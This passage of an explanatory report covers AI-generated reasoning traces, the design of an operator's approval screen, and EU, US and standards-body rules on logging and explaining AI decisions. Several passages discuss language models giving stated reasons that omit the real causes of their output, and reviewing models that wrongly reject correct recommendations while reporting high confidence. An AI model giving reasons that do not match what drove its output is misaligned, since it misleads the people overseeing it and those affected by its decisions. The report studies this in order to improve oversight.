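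When restaurant names were missing, about 60% of the mistaken rejections included the complaint that the model could not tell which restaurant an extract described. Adding the names eliminated this complaint. In many of the remaining cases, the model treated a criterion as violated because no extract confirmed it. Two of the models made such rejections more often as the number of checks claimed in the trace increased, perhaps because each claim was one more thing to verify. Qwen's stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (an average of 94.4 out of 100) as when it rightly accepted one (94.9).

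#### What a suspicious reviewer costs

Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of traces on the review of 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, with no names on the extracts. With no trace, the models miss 7 errors and reject 195 right recommendations. With a detailed trace, they miss no errors and reject 300 right ones. The detailed trace therefore prevents 7 missed errors but adds 105 mistaken rejections, so it is better only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection.

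The ratio depends heavily on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose the invented assistant is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, as before, and a reviewing model behaves the same way. The detailed trace would then prevent 1.4 missed errors and add 189 mistaken rejections, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed error cost more than 135 times as much as a mistaken rejection. If each mistaken rejection delays a saving of 30 euros an hour by two hours, it costs 60 euros, and a bad batch would have to cost more than 8,100 euros. Operators who receive so many false alarms may also stop reading them.

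A trace could still fool a model despite these results. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always on the screen, so the experiment did not test hidden errors such as a stuck analyser. The models caught nearly every error, so the experiment also could not show whether a trace might improve detection. Chen and colleagues did not give the tasks to people. The two steady models came from the same company, so the reason for their steadiness is unknown.

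### Designing and testing the approval screen

The experiments support putting each claim next to its source. When the trace was most elaborate, the three less steady models mistakenly rejected fewer actions if the extracts carried names, with the rate falling by 21 to 32 percentage points. People in the Magentic-UI studies liked links that led directly to the relevant passage. For the column, "impurity is 0.35%" should appear beside the name of the analyser, the time of the reading and a link to the plant's own data.

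The screen should also list assumptions, such as "assumes that the analyser is working; no laboratory sample since the feed change". It should mark unchecked requirements differently from those the evidence contradicts, a distinction that participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for. Because the ticks may have affected those participants' confidence, the plant should use ticks only for checks its own software has carried out, and mark the assistant's claims as claims.

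The full trace should stay one click away. Most operators won't read it for a routine cut, but the participants who had trouble following a summary went back to it. For decisions with larger consequences, the software could prompt operators to enter their own choice of steam flow before showing the assistant's figure. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Deciding first takes time, so it would suit a first run with a new feed better than a routine small adjustment.

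To find out whether a screen works, the plant has to count the errors operators catch. Ratings of trust and confidence cannot replace this count, since confidence rose in the third Magentic-UI study while the number of errors caught stayed the same. The test should take place in a simulator and mix correct recommendations with wrong ones.

Suppose that operators using one screen reject 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and 2 of 20 right ones. With a second screen, they reject 16 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones. They are readier to reject with the second screen, but there is no sign that they are better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Their d′, which measures that ability, is about 1.5 with the first screen and 1.4 with the second. The plant may still prefer the second screen if bad batches are expensive enough, but it would need many more than 20 cases of each kind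 to tell whether either screen improves detection.

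## What laws and standards require

Laws on AI and automated decisions can require a log of what a system did, a general description of how it works, or a reason for a single decision. An operator who must approve a recommendation needs the reason most, but the laws that require one usually give it to the person the decision affects, such as a borrower or a job applicant.

### The EU's AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a recruiter uses software that scores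 candidates, the software company is the provider and the recruiter's employer is the deployer.

#### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The new dates had not changed as of early October 2026.

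The Omnibus left the articles on logging, human oversight and explanation unchanged, but it kept an exemption for older systems. If a company puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

#### Events, not reasons

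The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after its sale, and supervise its daily operation. The article does not require the log to include the reasons for the system's recommendations.

The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Even there, the system does not have to record why it found a match.

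If Article 12 applied to the hypothetical column, a log linking the analyser reading, the model call, the recommendation and the approval could satisfy it. The plant would not have to store the assistant's chain of thought or find out whether the shift note affected the recommendation.

The provider and the deployer must both keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets out the provider's duty (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. For example, a plant that deletes its logs after six months could not use them to investigate a customer's complaint about something that happened eight months earlier.

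#### Information for the person in charge

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", information that helps the deployer interpret its output. They must also describe any features the system has for explaining an output. The provider can write this general description before the system has made any recommendations.

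The article also requires a system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A regulator could argue that some systems can meet this standard only by explaining individual outputs, but the article does not expressly require such explanations.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a recruiter, these rules should mean a usable system and the power to disagree with it, but they do not create a right to know why the software ranked one candidate above another.

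#### An explanation for the person affected

Article 86 is the Act's rule on individual decisions. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for an explanation if three conditions hold:

- the deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III;
- the decision has legal effects or similarly significant ones;
- the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

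The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. In a hypothetical case, a rejected candidate might learn that the software scored 60 applications, that the recruiter interviewed the ten with the highest scores, and that length of experience counted most. The article does not specify how closely the explanation must match what determined the score.

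Article 86 excludes the Annex III category for critical infrastructure, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

An edition of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* from before the Omnibus gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right, and the Omnibus did not change it. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, and the exemption for older systems also points to that date, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

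#### What a regulator can demand

The Omnibus also gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI. The office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except those related to products under Annex I. It can order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises, explain them, and retain relevant data. Its officials can also question staff during inspections. A company that kept only the minimum log may therefore have to explain much more than the log contains.

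#### The column assistant

The invented assistant would probably not count as high-risk. The column might fall under the EU's rules on pressure equipment, but the assistant is used only to save steam. Under the Omnibus, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. At the column, a bad recommendation spoils a batch. The assistant could count as high-risk if it advised operators on what to do when pressure rose.

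The plant would therefore have no duty under these articles to log or explain the recommendation. Even if the assistant were high-risk, Article 86 would not entitle the operator to an explanation, because the operator makes the decision and is not the person it affects.

### EU data protection law

When an organisation uses only automated processing of personal data to make a decision that significantly affects someone in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h). The organisation must normally provide it within a month.

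In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness too low. She asked the agency how it had reached that result.

The Court held that the agency had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

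That suggestion resembles the operator's fourth question, what would have changed the recommendation. An agency that used a language model would need a counterfactual test to answer it. The words "actually applied" also mean that a plausible explanation is not enough if the agency used some other procedure.

The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A national law cannot rule out disclosure in advance for all trade secrets.

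A decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if a human approves it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. If a recruiter or lender exercises real judgement, though, the GDPR's right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act could fill this gap for high-risk systems, since it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. AlgoSoc, a research programme on public values in an algorithmic society, has published an argument that this new right may have limited practical impact because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR right.

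The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case reported in August 2026 that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them.

### United States

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but two older rules deal directly with the basis of a single recommendation or decision.

#### Software that advises clinicians

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions from this regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

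The FDA's current guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers meet this condition by telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits, which inputs it needs, how its method works and how well it performed in studies. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant information behind the recommendation and point out missing or unexpected data. The guidance considers the exemption unsuitable for urgent decisions, because the clinician may not have time for a review.

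At the column, the same standard would call for an approval screen that puts each claim next to its source and lists the assumptions.

A developer that can't or won't meet the condition by revealing the basis of a recommendation can still go through the FDA's process for devices, which relies more on evidence that the product is safe and effective. American law is therefore compatible with London's argument that tested accuracy can matter more than explanation.

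#### Refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an application to notify the applicant, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason, but failing to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not.

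Those forbidden answers are as uninformative as "the model thought it was a good idea", because they are true of every applicant the scoring system rejects.

The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, a property called faithfulness in work on language models. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. An applicant may therefore learn that their income was too low but not how much more would have been enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that the applicant should be told how much more as well.

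### Technical standards

#### Logging

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, to give detailed instructions for meeting Article 12. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), groups the events to log by purpose, with headings for events that help to analyse hazardous situations, indicate major modifications, support monitoring after sale, or help the deployer supervise the system. No heading covers the reasons for an output.

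The European draft relies on an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The international draft covers the logging of events and gives a common structure for the information, for use alongside a risk management system. Members of ISO and IEC voted on it between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final draft stage, while the European standard was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. An entry for the international standard still listed it as a final draft in September.

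A companion standard on human oversight is also unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, scheduled public comments on the draft, titled *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), to close on 7 October 2026.

#### Levels of transparency

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, comes closer to what an operator needs. It defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that its recipient can understand. It sets separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. The scale for users has six levels:

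| Level | What the user gets | At the invented column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The figure 12.0 t/h |
| 1 | Documents on how the system works | A manual with the formula |
| 2 | Interactive training | Practice in a simulator |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | "Step 7 requires the least steam, and the analyser reads 0.35%" |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | "With a limit of 0.425%, I would recommend 12.5 t/h" |
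| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user | More detail after a feed change, less in steady running |

The standard does not require the same level for every system. A company can use the scale to specify what it wants to buy or to assess what it already has.

A higher level does not guarantee a more accurate answer. A language model can produce text for levels 3, 4 and 5 without special preparation, and the experiments on stated reasons show that such text can omit a cause. To meet the standard's definition, the supplier would have to show that the answers reflect what caused the behaviour. For level 4, it could run the model with the changed limit and check whether the result matches the prediction.

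#### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for pilots, air traffic controllers and others while they are using a system. In guidance published in 2024, it describes explanations that are understandable, reliable and relevant, with suitable detail and timing.

The developer has to identify which outputs need an explanation and design each explanation so that the user can judge whether the proposed action is appropriate. The level of detail depends on the user's expertise and the situation, and the timing depends on how urgent the task is. A pilot with ten seconds to react may need a single line, with more detail available later on request. Of the texts discussed here, this guidance best fits the operator's position, but it is meant for developers seeking approval and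 does not give pilots an enforceable right to an explanation.

The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. Under the Omnibus, the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI safety components.

### The duties compared

| Rule | What is owed | By whom and to whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | A log of events | The provider builds it in for deployers and authorities | Throughout the system's life |
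| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | A general description and the means of oversight | Provider to deployer and its overseers | With the system and during use |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Stored logs | Provider and deployer keep them for monitoring and investigation | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of one decision | Deployer to the person affected | On request, after the decision |
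| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The organisation that controls the data to that person | On request, normally within a month |
| FDA exemption | The basis of one recommendation | Developer to clinician | Before the clinician acts |
| US credit law | Specific principal reasons for one refusal | Lender to applicant | Generally within 30 days, or on request |
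| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | A log of events | An organisation that adopts the standard, for its own use and its auditors' | During operation |
| IEEE 7001, level 3 (voluntary) | A reason for the latest action | Supplier to user | Immediately, on request |
| EASA guidance | An explanation suited to the task | Developer to pilot or controller | In time for the decision |

### Paperwork or understanding

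Critics argue that duties like these produce documents rather than understanding. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made an early version of this argument in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right to information but lack the time and expertise to use it, much as they click through privacy notices.

Companies can document controls without using them. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that firms preparing for the AI Act often present an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what that person can decide, what should make them intervene, whom they should contact, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

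Even a complete log may miss an important failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* points out that many serious failures come from confusion between people and systems over who was responsible for what, or whether anyone exercised oversight. A log of inputs, outputs and errors does not capture this. At the column, it could record the operator's approval at 14:05 but not that the operator thought a colleague had already checked the analyser. The paper proposes a minimum record of such interactions, which would help with this problem but add to the paperwork.

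People often need an explanation before they can use their other rights. A business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) makes this point about claims for compensation and legal action. The woman who was refused a phone contract could hardly challenge the assessment without knowing how the agency had reached it. Explanations can be useful even if most people never ask for one, because a single successful challenge may expose a fault that affects thousands of others.

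A similar argument supports keeping logs, because a counterfactual test needs the original prompt. But Article 12 does not clearly require logs detailed enough for such a test, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to find out why its system made a recommendation.

The criticism is therefore strongest against general descriptions and logs that nobody uses. It is weaker against the rules on credit and automated decisions, because an applicant or a court can compare the stated reason with the factors the company used. A lender that copies a language model's own explanation into a refusal letter may give the applicant a well-worded reason that had no effect on the decision. To comply with those rules, the lender has to test which factors mattered or use a method whose factors it can read directly.
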